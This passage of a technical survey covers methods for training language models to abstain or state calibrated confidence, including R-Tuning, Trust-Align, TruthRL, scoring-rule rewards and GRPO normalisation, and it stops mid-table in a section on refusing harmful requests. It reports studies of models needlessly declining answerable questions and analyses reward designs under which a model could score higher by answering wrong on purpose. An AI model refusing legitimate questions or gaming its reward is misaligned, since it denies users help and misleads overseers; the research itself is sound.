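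| Model abstains but knows the answer | 0 | 40 |

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed models' tendency to guess in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, on April 19, 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). The Decoder reported that he divided hallucinations (confident false statements) into two types, one of which is a habit of completing a pattern without expressing uncertainty. He argued that imitation alone could not solve the problem and that reinforcement learning could help, according to Upcarta's summary of the talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The idea had already appeared in Leo Gao's 2021 post "Behavior cloning is miscalibrated" (behaviour cloning is another name for learning by imitation).

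### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the conjecture on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, and each time took its most likely answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of questions. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts.

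The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, it got worse at answering other questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the set is known and half unknown, learning only the known half gives 40.6% accuracy, and learning everything gives 36.4%.

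Some of the damage was to facts the model had known well. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the best-known facts was 95.6% if training stopped early, but 55.8% if it continued until the model had learned the whole set. The counting argument above does not predict this, since it concerns only questions the model can't answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to produce that fact's answer in unrelated contexts, which may explain the drop.

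Stopping early or leaving out the unknown facts prevented most of the damage, but neither teaches a model to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With half the training set relabelled, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without relabelling, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. Relabelling cut wrong answers from 57% of all questions to 22%, but also cut correct answers from 43% to 36%.

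Which questions carry the "I don't know" labels matters more than how many do. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model learns one "blind guess" for all the training questions on which it has nothing to go on. This is the response distribution $P$ with the lowest total loss on those questions:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

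where $s_i$ is the target response, or the reward function in reinforcement learning. Under SFT, the blind guess is simply the mix of responses in the unfamiliar examples. In a multiple-choice test, the researchers arranged for the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions to be half B and half C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's choices approached half B and half C.

They then trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. When they labelled unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model abstained more as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of these labels regardless of familiarity, its rate of abstention did not depend on familiarity. Both runs used the same algorithm, so the difference came from which questions had that label. Changing the algorithm is not enough by itself either, since models trained with PPO still guessed on unfamiliar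 questions when the reward penalised abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer.

### Imitating an expert who can see more

Question-and-answer data is one case of a wider problem, where the demonstrator acts on information the model does not have. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model trained on such demonstrations can also treat its own outputs as evidence.

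In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of these choices, which don't include what the expert was told. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, which is reasonable. But in every record the opened box held the prize, so as soon as the model has picked box 1, it predicts with certainty that the prize is there. In symbols, it uses

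$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{box 1 chosen}) = 1$$

when the right value is

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid do(\text{box 1 chosen})) = \tfrac12$$

The $do$ marks a choice that the model made itself, without the expert's information.

A model that makes this error can become more confident in a wrong choice just by repeating it. Suppose there are five slot machines, and an expert picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that treats its own choices as the expert's will give machine 3 a 60% chance of being the best after picking it once, and 90% after picking it twice, before considering any payouts. In three simulated runs, such a model settled on the wrong machine twice, while a model that learned only from the payouts found the best machine every time.

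Something similar may happen when a language model guesses a birthplace. People who know a birthplace treat it as correct in the sentences that follow, so a model trained on their text is likely to treat its guess as correct too.

Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training while the expert shows what it would have done at each point. This requires an expert to be available during training, and they describe learning this from recorded demonstrations as an open problem. Their method also doesn't teach the model to abstain. If leaving both boxes shut were an option, the informed expert would never choose it, so even a model that imitated the expert perfectly would keep opening one at random.

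Recent work on self-distillation raises the same issue. In this method, one copy of a model sees the solution to a problem and teaches another copy that sees only the question. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under one standard loss, the student can at best match the average of the teacher's responses over everything the teacher might have seen. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the field, describes earlier work on this "imitation gap".

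A student that learns the average of a teacher's confident answers does not learn to express doubt. If ten birthplaces are equally plausible, the student gives each a probability of 10% and gives "I don't know" none, because the teacher never wrote it. The student can also pick up phrases that make sense only for the teacher. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports students that referred to "the given solution" when they had been given only a question.

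*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how seeing the solution affects a model's expressions of uncertainty. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was given 100 hard mathematics problems, with and without the full solution. With the solution, words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from 182.5 per response to 8.8. The responses were also much shorter, but the rate per thousand tokens still fell from about 14 to 5.

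They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. The original model scored 54.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. It scored 51.0% after training on its unaided responses, but only 20.2% after training on the responses written with the solution. Length may explain part of the drop, since the responses written with the solution averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unaided ones about 12,000, and a model that imitates short responses has less room to find its mistakes. Every training response was correct, so checking examples for correctness would not have caught the problem.

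### Labels based on the model's own answers

If the trouble is that writers can't see what the model knows, developers can measure it and write the examples accordingly. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, do this in four steps:

1. Put every training question to the model before fine-tuning.
2. Compare its answers with the reference answers, and sort the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
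3. Add "I am sure" to the reference answer if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. Another version replaces the answer to each missed question with an expression of uncertainty.
4. Fine-tune the model on these responses with the usual cross-entropy loss.

With only the data changed, the labels in the example with 90 and 50 now mark 50 questions as sure and 50 as unsure, which is what the developers want the model to learn.

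A variant needs no reference answers. It samples ten answers to each question from the model, computes their entropy, and labels the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure". Its weakness is that it labels a question "sure" when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

The original results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues scored how well each model's confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones. On a broad multiple-choice test, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. But on subject areas of another dataset that were left out of training, the 7-billion-parameter version scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6) than with ordinary fine-tuning (78.1).

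A small number of examples can shift how often a model abstains. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for each of four models using influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. They then retrained the models with the selected examples changed. Rewriting the responses as abstentions made the models abstain more on unanswerable questions, and rewriting them to encourage answering made the models abstain less. Rewriting random examples had a much smaller effect. Deleting the selected examples, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects. This is plausible, because deleting a confident answer doesn't show the model what to write instead.

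However, most of the questions in that experiment have no known answer or rest on a false premise, so a human writer can see that abstaining is right. The main measure also counts only abstentions on unanswerable questions, so a model that abstained on everything would get a perfect score.

### Labels that go out of date

R-Tuning labels each question once, using the original model, but fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, accuracy on facts the model half knew was 60.1% after fine-tuning on the best-known facts and 69.9% after fine-tuning on half-known facts. Outdated labels can train the model to withhold answers it has since learned, or to guess at facts it has since lost.

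Giving the model documents to read also changes what it can answer, so *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) bases its labels on what the model can answer with the retrieved documents.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) recomputes the labels throughout training. Its method, FiSCoRe, uses GRPO to sample ten answers to each question from the current model and groups them by meaning. The model earns a reward for marking an answer "sure" if its group contains at least five answers, or "unsure" if the group is smaller. A separate reward for correct answers discourages the model from repeating the same wrong answer.

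The table gives reliability scores for Llama 3 8B. A model scores 100 if it correctly answers everything the original model knew and abstains on everything else. Semantic entropy measures the spread of a model's answers after grouping them by meaning.

| Method | Source of labels | Training domain | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (SFT) | One answer from the original model | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
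| SE-Tuning (SFT) | Semantic entropy | 76.6 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| GRPO-SE | Same training data as SE-Tuning | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| FiSCoRe (GRPO) | Recomputed during training | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

The SFT methods did best on the kind of question used in training, but they made the model abstain far too often on other kinds. After R-Tuning, the model answered 26.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly, down from 68.4%.

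The two middle rows are the most useful to compare because they share their training data. Switching from SFT to GRPO raised the score by 10 to 26 points on the three other datasets, so the algorithm seems to affect how well abstention carries over to new questions. FiSCoRe gained another 5 to 12 points. That gain can't all be credited to fresher labels, because FiSCoRe also judges each answer instead of each question.

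### Borderline questions and internal signals

Many questions are neither clearly known nor clearly unknown. In the PaLM experiments, the model answered 40% of questions correctly on some attempts but not others. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, a label based on one random sample will be "known" 30% of the time. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model with no knowledge still gets a quarter right by luck, and R-Tuning wrongly marks those as known. A model can also know the answer but give it in a form that the scoring program rejects.

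An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, look inside the model instead. They take the model's internal activations $x$ at the last token of the question, before it starts to answer, and train a simple linear classifier (a probe) to predict whether the answer will be right. The signed distance from the probe's boundary serves as a measure of confidence:

$$d(x) = \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

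where $w$ and $b$ are the probe's learned weights. A large positive value means the probe strongly predicts a correct answer, and a large negative value a wrong one. Near zero, known and unknown questions overlap. The method, GeoDe, keeps only the quarter of questions furthest from the boundary, labels them by the side they fall on, and fine-tunes the model on those with SFT.

On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B had a reliability score of 74.4 with R-Tuning, 75.7 with the probe's labels but no filtering, and 77.1 with GeoDe. On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard questions, the scores were 25.4, 22.6 and 30.7. Compared with R-Tuning, the probe's labels alone raised the score on TriviaQA but lowered it on SimpleQA. Dropping the ambiguous questions as well raised it on both.

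The gains are modest, and two problems remain. The probe's labels are based on the original model, so they go out of date like any other labels. The model also gets no examples of borderline questions, so its behaviour on them depends on how it generalises from the clear cases.

### The Trust-Align models

Song and colleagues trained the Trust-Align models to answer from retrieved documents and to abstain when the documents don't contain the answer. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested two of these models on questions about the video game Minecraft. For each question, the model received five passages from a March 2025 version of a fan wiki. That version contains the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 are about features that the wiki covered only later, so the model should say that it lacks the information.

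| Model | Abstained correctly on unanswerable questions | Attempted answerable questions | Accuracy on all answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

The models now abstain when they should, but they also decline more than half of the answerable questions. Whether they decline a question is only weakly related to whether they could answer it correctly. On the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, the model it started from was 43.2% accurate, not far below its 49.1% overall. For the 7B model, the figures were 52.4% and 57.9%.

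Preference optimisation, which Song and colleagues used, has the same limitation as imitation if its labels don't take account of what the model knows. Song and colleagues labelled abstention as the better response whenever the documents lacked the answer, even if the model could have answered from memory, which the Minecraft test allows.

The labelling rule explains only part of the result. For 91% of the answerable questions, the five passages included the one with the answer. A model that followed the rule perfectly would have declined at most about 9% of the answerable questions, but the Trust-Align models declined 56% and 57%. Most of the excess must come from the models misjudging whether the passages contained the answer. Thakur and colleagues note that the test differs from the setting the models were trained for, so poor transfer to new material is a likely cause, as it was for R-Tuning.

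A strict rule can also make models abstain often without any fine-tuning. When Thakur and colleagues told six other models to answer only from a single retrieved passage, the models declined to answer 33% to 78% of answerable questions. With a prompt that allowed them to use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19%. Many of the extra abstentions were correct under the strict instruction, because only 46% of the questions came with the passage they were based on.

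To separate the causes, researchers could retrain the Trust-Align models on the same questions and documents, but with labels based on what each model can answer when given the documents. If the new models still declined half of the answerable Minecraft questions, the labelling rule would not be the cause.

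## Rewarding abstention and honest confidence

With supervised training, someone has to find out what a model knows before writing its examples. Reinforcement learning can skip that step, because it scores the model's own answers, and a model that doesn't know the answer will usually get it wrong. But the usual reward still teaches the model to guess rather than abstain.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

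RLVR normally gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p$ on average and writing "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing has the higher expected reward even when $p$ is one in a million. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that abstaining is never optimal under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Popular benchmarks create the same incentive. Of the ten the paper examines, nine give no credit for abstaining and one gives partial credit.

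The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs $c$, answering is worth $p - c(1-p)$, which is zero when $c = p/(1-p)$. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, developers can therefore use the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains} \\ -\dfrac{t}{1-t} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

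For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. (The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) A model that is 60% sure should therefore abstain, because its expected reward for answering is $0.6 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.6$. Under the usual reward, it would be +0.6.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. If the threshold is hidden, no single model can be best at every threshold unless it is always right. If the prompt states it, one model can answer freely at 50% and abstain more often at 90%. Evaluators can check whether the model does this by comparing its error rates at different thresholds, without asking it to state its confidence.

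This reward works at the optimum for every family of reinforcement learning algorithms. Answering only when confidence is above a threshold is a deterministic rule, so even a greedy Q-learner could express it, provided something in its input or internal state indicates how likely it is to be right. For policy-gradient methods, the harder part is reaching that rule during training.

### Abstentions that training never samples

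A reward for abstaining has no effect in a group where no response abstains, as with the rewards that steer a model towards chosen proportions. Suppose a model abstains in 0.1% of its samples and GRPO draws eight responses per question. The chance that a group contains an abstention is $1 - 0.999^8$, or 0.8%, so more than 99% of groups give no direct evidence about whether abstaining is better than guessing. If the model abstains 5% of the time, 34% of groups contain an abstention.

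Ordinary RLVR tends to make abstentions rarer. When a group contains a right answer, any abstention scores below the group average and becomes less likely. When it contains none, every response scores the same and the model learns nothing from the group under GRPO. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward that treated abstentions and wrong answers alike, and the model soon almost stopped abstaining. When the reward was instead 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the model kept abstaining on some questions. If developers add a reward for abstention only after a long run of ordinary RLVR, the model may therefore produce too few abstentions to reward.

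This is why a short supervised stage often comes first. Its examples only have to make abstention common enough for reinforcement learning to compare it with answering, even if they don't show exactly when to abstain.

### What normalisation does to the penalty

After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO normally also divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

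Suppose four responses in a group of eight are wrong and four are abstentions. Each abstention gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects the update only in groups that contain at least one right answer, one wrong answer and one abstention.

Normalisation can therefore move the threshold that the developers chose. With groups of two, an abstention gets +1 if the other response is wrong and −1 if it is right, so the threshold is 50% whatever the penalty. With groups of eight, take a penalty of 9, which should make the model abstain unless it is 90% sure, and suppose that abstentions are still rare. In a group with one abstention, the advantage of that abstention depends on the other seven responses:

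| Other seven responses | Advantage of the abstention |
|---|---|
| 7 right | −2.65 |
| 6 right, 1 wrong | +0.11 |
| 5 right, 2 wrong | +0.38 |
| 4 right, 3 wrong | +0.60 |

A single wrong answer costs a lot, but it also inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the credit for having abstained. If you average over all possible groups, abstention gains ground only when the model's answers are right less than about 74% of the time. A model that is right 80% of the time will learn to answer, even though each answer loses one point on average. (This calculation treats abstaining as a single action and ignores clipping.)

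Leaving out the division by the standard deviation avoids the distortion. So does using a penalty of 1, as Wei and colleagues did, because the rewards for right and wrong answers are then equally far from zero and the threshold stays at 50%.

### What happens to abstention at each training stage

A model should abstain when it lacks the answer, and also when nobody could answer from the information given. For example, a dog owner might ask how much medicine to give for a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight.

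*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gathers more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack essential details, others rest on a false premise, and others have no known or agreed answer. A language model judged whether each response abstained, and it was right in 88% of the cases that people checked.

Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention in the versions of Tülu 3 that its developers released after each training stage. SFT and then DPO mostly made the model abstain more often on unanswerable questions. However, abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during SFT, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. RLVR, the last stage, reduced abstention overall. It used PPO on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program can check, so the data, as well as the reward, may have contributed to the fall.

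They also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science questions. This result is weak evidence about policy gradients, because both models learned to reason through SFT on the written reasoning of stronger models. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, it solved more problems but abstained no more often, and on one dataset less often. Its reasoning often included doubts that its final answer left out. All the models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025.

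Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the role of the data more directly. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems and told the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. In one version, they replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable variants, which another model made by deleting key information or making it vague. Abstaining earned a reward of 1 on an unanswerable problem and 0 on an answerable one.

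| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems, ordinary data | Same, with 10% unanswerable | Accuracy on MATH-500, ordinary data | Same, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 70% | 70% |

Both versions used the same algorithm, so much of the damage from ordinary training came from never giving the model problems that rewarded abstaining. The exception is the small mathematics model, which hardly learned to abstain on these problems, possibly because it almost never sampled an abstention.

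Accuracy fell more on some other tests. On problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, it fell by 3 to 10 percentage points, although that test has only 40 problems. Shi and colleagues also checked 300 of the rewritten problems in the training data and found that about 13% were not valid unanswerable problems.

This reward teaches a model to recognise unanswerable problems, but not to abstain when an answerable one is too hard. Once the model is certain that a problem has an answer, abstaining earns nothing, while a wild guess might earn 1.

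### Better judgement or just more abstention

A model can reduce its wrong answers by learning which questions to avoid or by answering fewer questions overall. Many headline scores don't distinguish between the two. Wei and colleagues, for example, subtract the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which is higher than the −20.9 Llama 3.1 8B scored before training.

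A more informative measure is the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. Abstaining at random doesn't change this share. The table gives Wei and colleagues' averages over four question-answering datasets for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieved documents. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
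| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning for correctness only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| R-Tuning (SFT) | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL made the model abstain about equally often. The answers it still gave became much more reliable after TruthRL but no more reliable after R-Tuning, so R-Tuning had not made the model better at judging when to abstain. Per hundred questions, the model trained with TruthRL gave about 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones than a model trained for correctness alone.

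Part of this gain could come from abstaining more on MuSiQue, the hardest dataset, but TruthRL also helped within single datasets. On Natural Questions, 59% of its answers were right, compared with 47% after training for correctness. TruthRL's reward makes answering worthwhile only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. The model was still overconfident on MuSiQue, where it gave about twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

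In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain on unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. They began with SFT on 4,600 examples, then used GRPO on a mix of questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. On unanswerable questions, abstaining scored 0.3 and a correct explanation added 0.7. On answerable questions, a right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0, and abstaining −1.

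They also trained versions with parts of the method left out. The difference between the two abstention rates below roughly measures judgement, since it is zero for a model that abstains equally often on both kinds of question.

| Version | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable | Difference | Abstained and correctly explained | Accuracy, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | −9.4 | 0.6% | 48.8% |
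| SFT only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 34.6 | 37.0% | 55.4% |
| GRPO only | 65.1% | 12.5% | 52.6 | 8.5% | 53.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1% | 20.4% | 47.7 | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| Same, no penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.2 | 63.8% | 46.1% |
| Same, no unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 3.9 | 3.1% | 67.5% |

The original model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so the full method clearly improved its judgement. The penalty for needless abstention mainly changed how often the model abstained, since removing it raised both abstention rates by about 15 points and left the difference between them almost unchanged.

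The results also fit the sampling argument. The original model abstained on 9.4% of unanswerable questions, so about 55% of groups of eight samples would contain at least one abstention. GRPO could therefore teach the model when to abstain without a supervised stage. But the model abstained with a correct explanation only 0.6% of the time, so only about 5% of groups would contain an example. GRPO alone raised the rate of correctly explained abstentions to just 8.5%, and SFT made a large difference to this rarer behaviour.

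Supervised training could also teach the model when to abstain. When Liang and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with much more supervised data, written by the larger DeepSeek-V3, the gap between abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions was 54.3 points, larger than with their full method. But accuracy on answerable questions was 47.1%, ten points lower than with the full method. The full method's improvement carried over to another benchmark that the model had not seen in training, but it was much smaller there. Abstention rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on unanswerable questions and from 15.3% to 16.8% on answerable ones.

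Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tried to improve the reasoning that leads to an abstention. They found that models typically noticed missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on. Their reward, SURE, therefore charges for reasoning after that point:

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{accuracy} - 0.5 \times \frac{n-k}{n}$$

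Here accuracy is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. If the reasoning first identifies missing information in sentence 10 and ends after 40 sentences, a correct abstention receives a reward of 0.625. If it ends after 12, the reward is 0.917. A model could also raise its reward by identifying the missing information later, but in the experiments the models shortened their reasoning instead.

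Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, SURE raised the rate of correct abstention by 17.5 percentage points on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. Rewarding accuracy alone also increased abstention, because about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable and a correct abstention counted as accurate. The special reward therefore explains the shorter reasoning better than it explains the increase in abstention.

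It is less clear how much of SURE's gain reflects better judgement. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe their second measure as the accuracy of the answers models gave, which may leave out answerable questions that the models declined to answer. Reporting how often models abstained needlessly, as Liang and colleagues do, would settle this.

### Rewarding a stated confidence

A model can give its best answer and state how confident it is, instead of deciding whether to abstain. The "sure" and "unsure" labels that An and Xu reward are a simple version of this. A numerical confidence gives more information, but training has to reward the model for stating it honestly.

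Proper scoring rules provide that reason. They score probability forecasts so that a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, in which the penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states 80% confidence receives a penalty of 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

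The Brier score is not enough by itself. A model that is honestly 60% sure expects a charge of 0.24, but it can avoid any charge by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of 0%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtract the Brier charge from the usual reward for correctness. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

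$$p - \big[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2\,\big]$$

Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the best confidence to state is $q = p$. Substituting that value gives

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and an absurd answer earns 0. But the incentive is weak on very hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 under the usual reward.

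Not every proper scoring rule works in this combination. The logarithmic score charges $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, which has no upper limit. With an honest confidence, the expected reward becomes

$$p + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.6$ this is −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% still scores 0. A model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right would therefore score higher on average by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that no finite weight on correctness removes the problem. A large weight does make it very small. With a weight of 10, a deliberate error scores higher on average only when the best answer has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right.

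### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper by Kalai and colleagues, Vempala argued that post-training destroys a model's calibration by treating "I don't know" as an error. Experiments by Damani and colleagues complicate this claim, at least for confidence that a model states in words.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. They used HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They compared their reward with an ordinary reward for correctness. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The ranking score is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.50 is no better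 than guessing.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Ranking, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other datasets | Ranking, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness minus Brier charge | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The original model was already badly calibrated. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA and increased it on the other datasets. Both results are what you would expect from a model that always claims to be 100% sure, because such a model's calibration error equals its error rate, which was 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other datasets. The improvement on HotpotQA therefore came from more correct answers, not more honest confidence.

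The comparison is slightly biased towards the new reward, because the model trained for correctness had not been trained to state its confidence. Asking that model to reason about its uncertainty first only lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of only 0.09 even without that reasoning, so most of the gain came from the reward. However, the error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large.

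### Putting the threshold outside the model

Once a confidence estimate exists, a separate program can handle abstention instead of the model. It shows the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. This is Chow's rule, from statistical decision theory. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores $-c$ and abstaining scores 0, the best threshold is $c/(1+c)$. When $c = 3$, that is 75%, the same threshold that a model learns from the three-level reward. Developers can change the program's threshold without retraining the model.

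The rule needs an estimate that separates good answers from bad ones, and calibration alone doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 40% chance on each of another 50. The table shows the expected results with a threshold of 75% and a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer.

| Estimated confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
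| 100% for every answer | 65 | 35 | 0 | −40 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90% or 40%, whichever is true | 45 | 5 | 50 | 30 |

If 65% of a model's answers are right, a confidence estimate of 65% for every answer is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Developers can correct estimates that are consistently too high by rescaling them, but this won't recover a ranking that the estimates don't contain.

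Damani and colleagues tested outside estimates of confidence by training a second language model to predict whether the answers of the model trained for correctness were right. On HotpotQA, this predictor's ranking score was 0.66, close to the 0.69 of the model trained with their own reward, although the stated confidence of the model trained for correctness was uninformative. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the predictor scored higher than the model trained with their reward, 0.78 against 0.67. On unfamiliar datasets it scored lower, 0.58 against 0.68 after training on HotpotQA and 0.55 against 0.60 after training on mathematics. Using the predictor also requires running two large models. A linear probe on the activations of the model trained for correctness needs much less compute, but it scored only 0.55 on HotpotQA.

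A system can abstain by applying a threshold outside the model, withholding any answer whose confidence estimate is too low. The training algorithm then doesn't affect how well the system abstains, provided that the model always proposes an answer, the estimate is equally informative whichever algorithm trained the model, and abstaining only means withholding the finished answer. Under these conditions, a greedy Q-learner or a model trained to guess would abstain just as well as one trained with a special reward, although the algorithm can still affect how many answers are right.

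Results on unfamiliar datasets show that the estimate is more informative in some cases than others, so training the model itself can still help. Long responses are also harder to handle, because a single confidence figure for a whole biography doesn't show which sentences to remove. If an agent acts while it works, a check on its final answer comes too late to stop it from deleting a file or sending an email, so the estimate has to cover each action before the agent takes it.

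## Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones

Developers want a model to refuse requests when answering would help someone cause serious damage. They also want it to answer the many harmless requests that sound similar, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

A model's refusals are *calibrated* if they depend on the likely harm and benefit of answering, and if the model treats similar requests alike. The model usually can't see who is asking, so it has to consider everyone who might send the same request. Suppose a full answer provides 10 units of benefit if the user is well-meaning and does 100 units of harm if the user is malicious. For a general explanation without practical detail, the benefit is 6 units and the harm is 5. The table gives the average value of each response.

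| Share of users who are malicious | Full answer | General explanation | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 5.9 | 0 |
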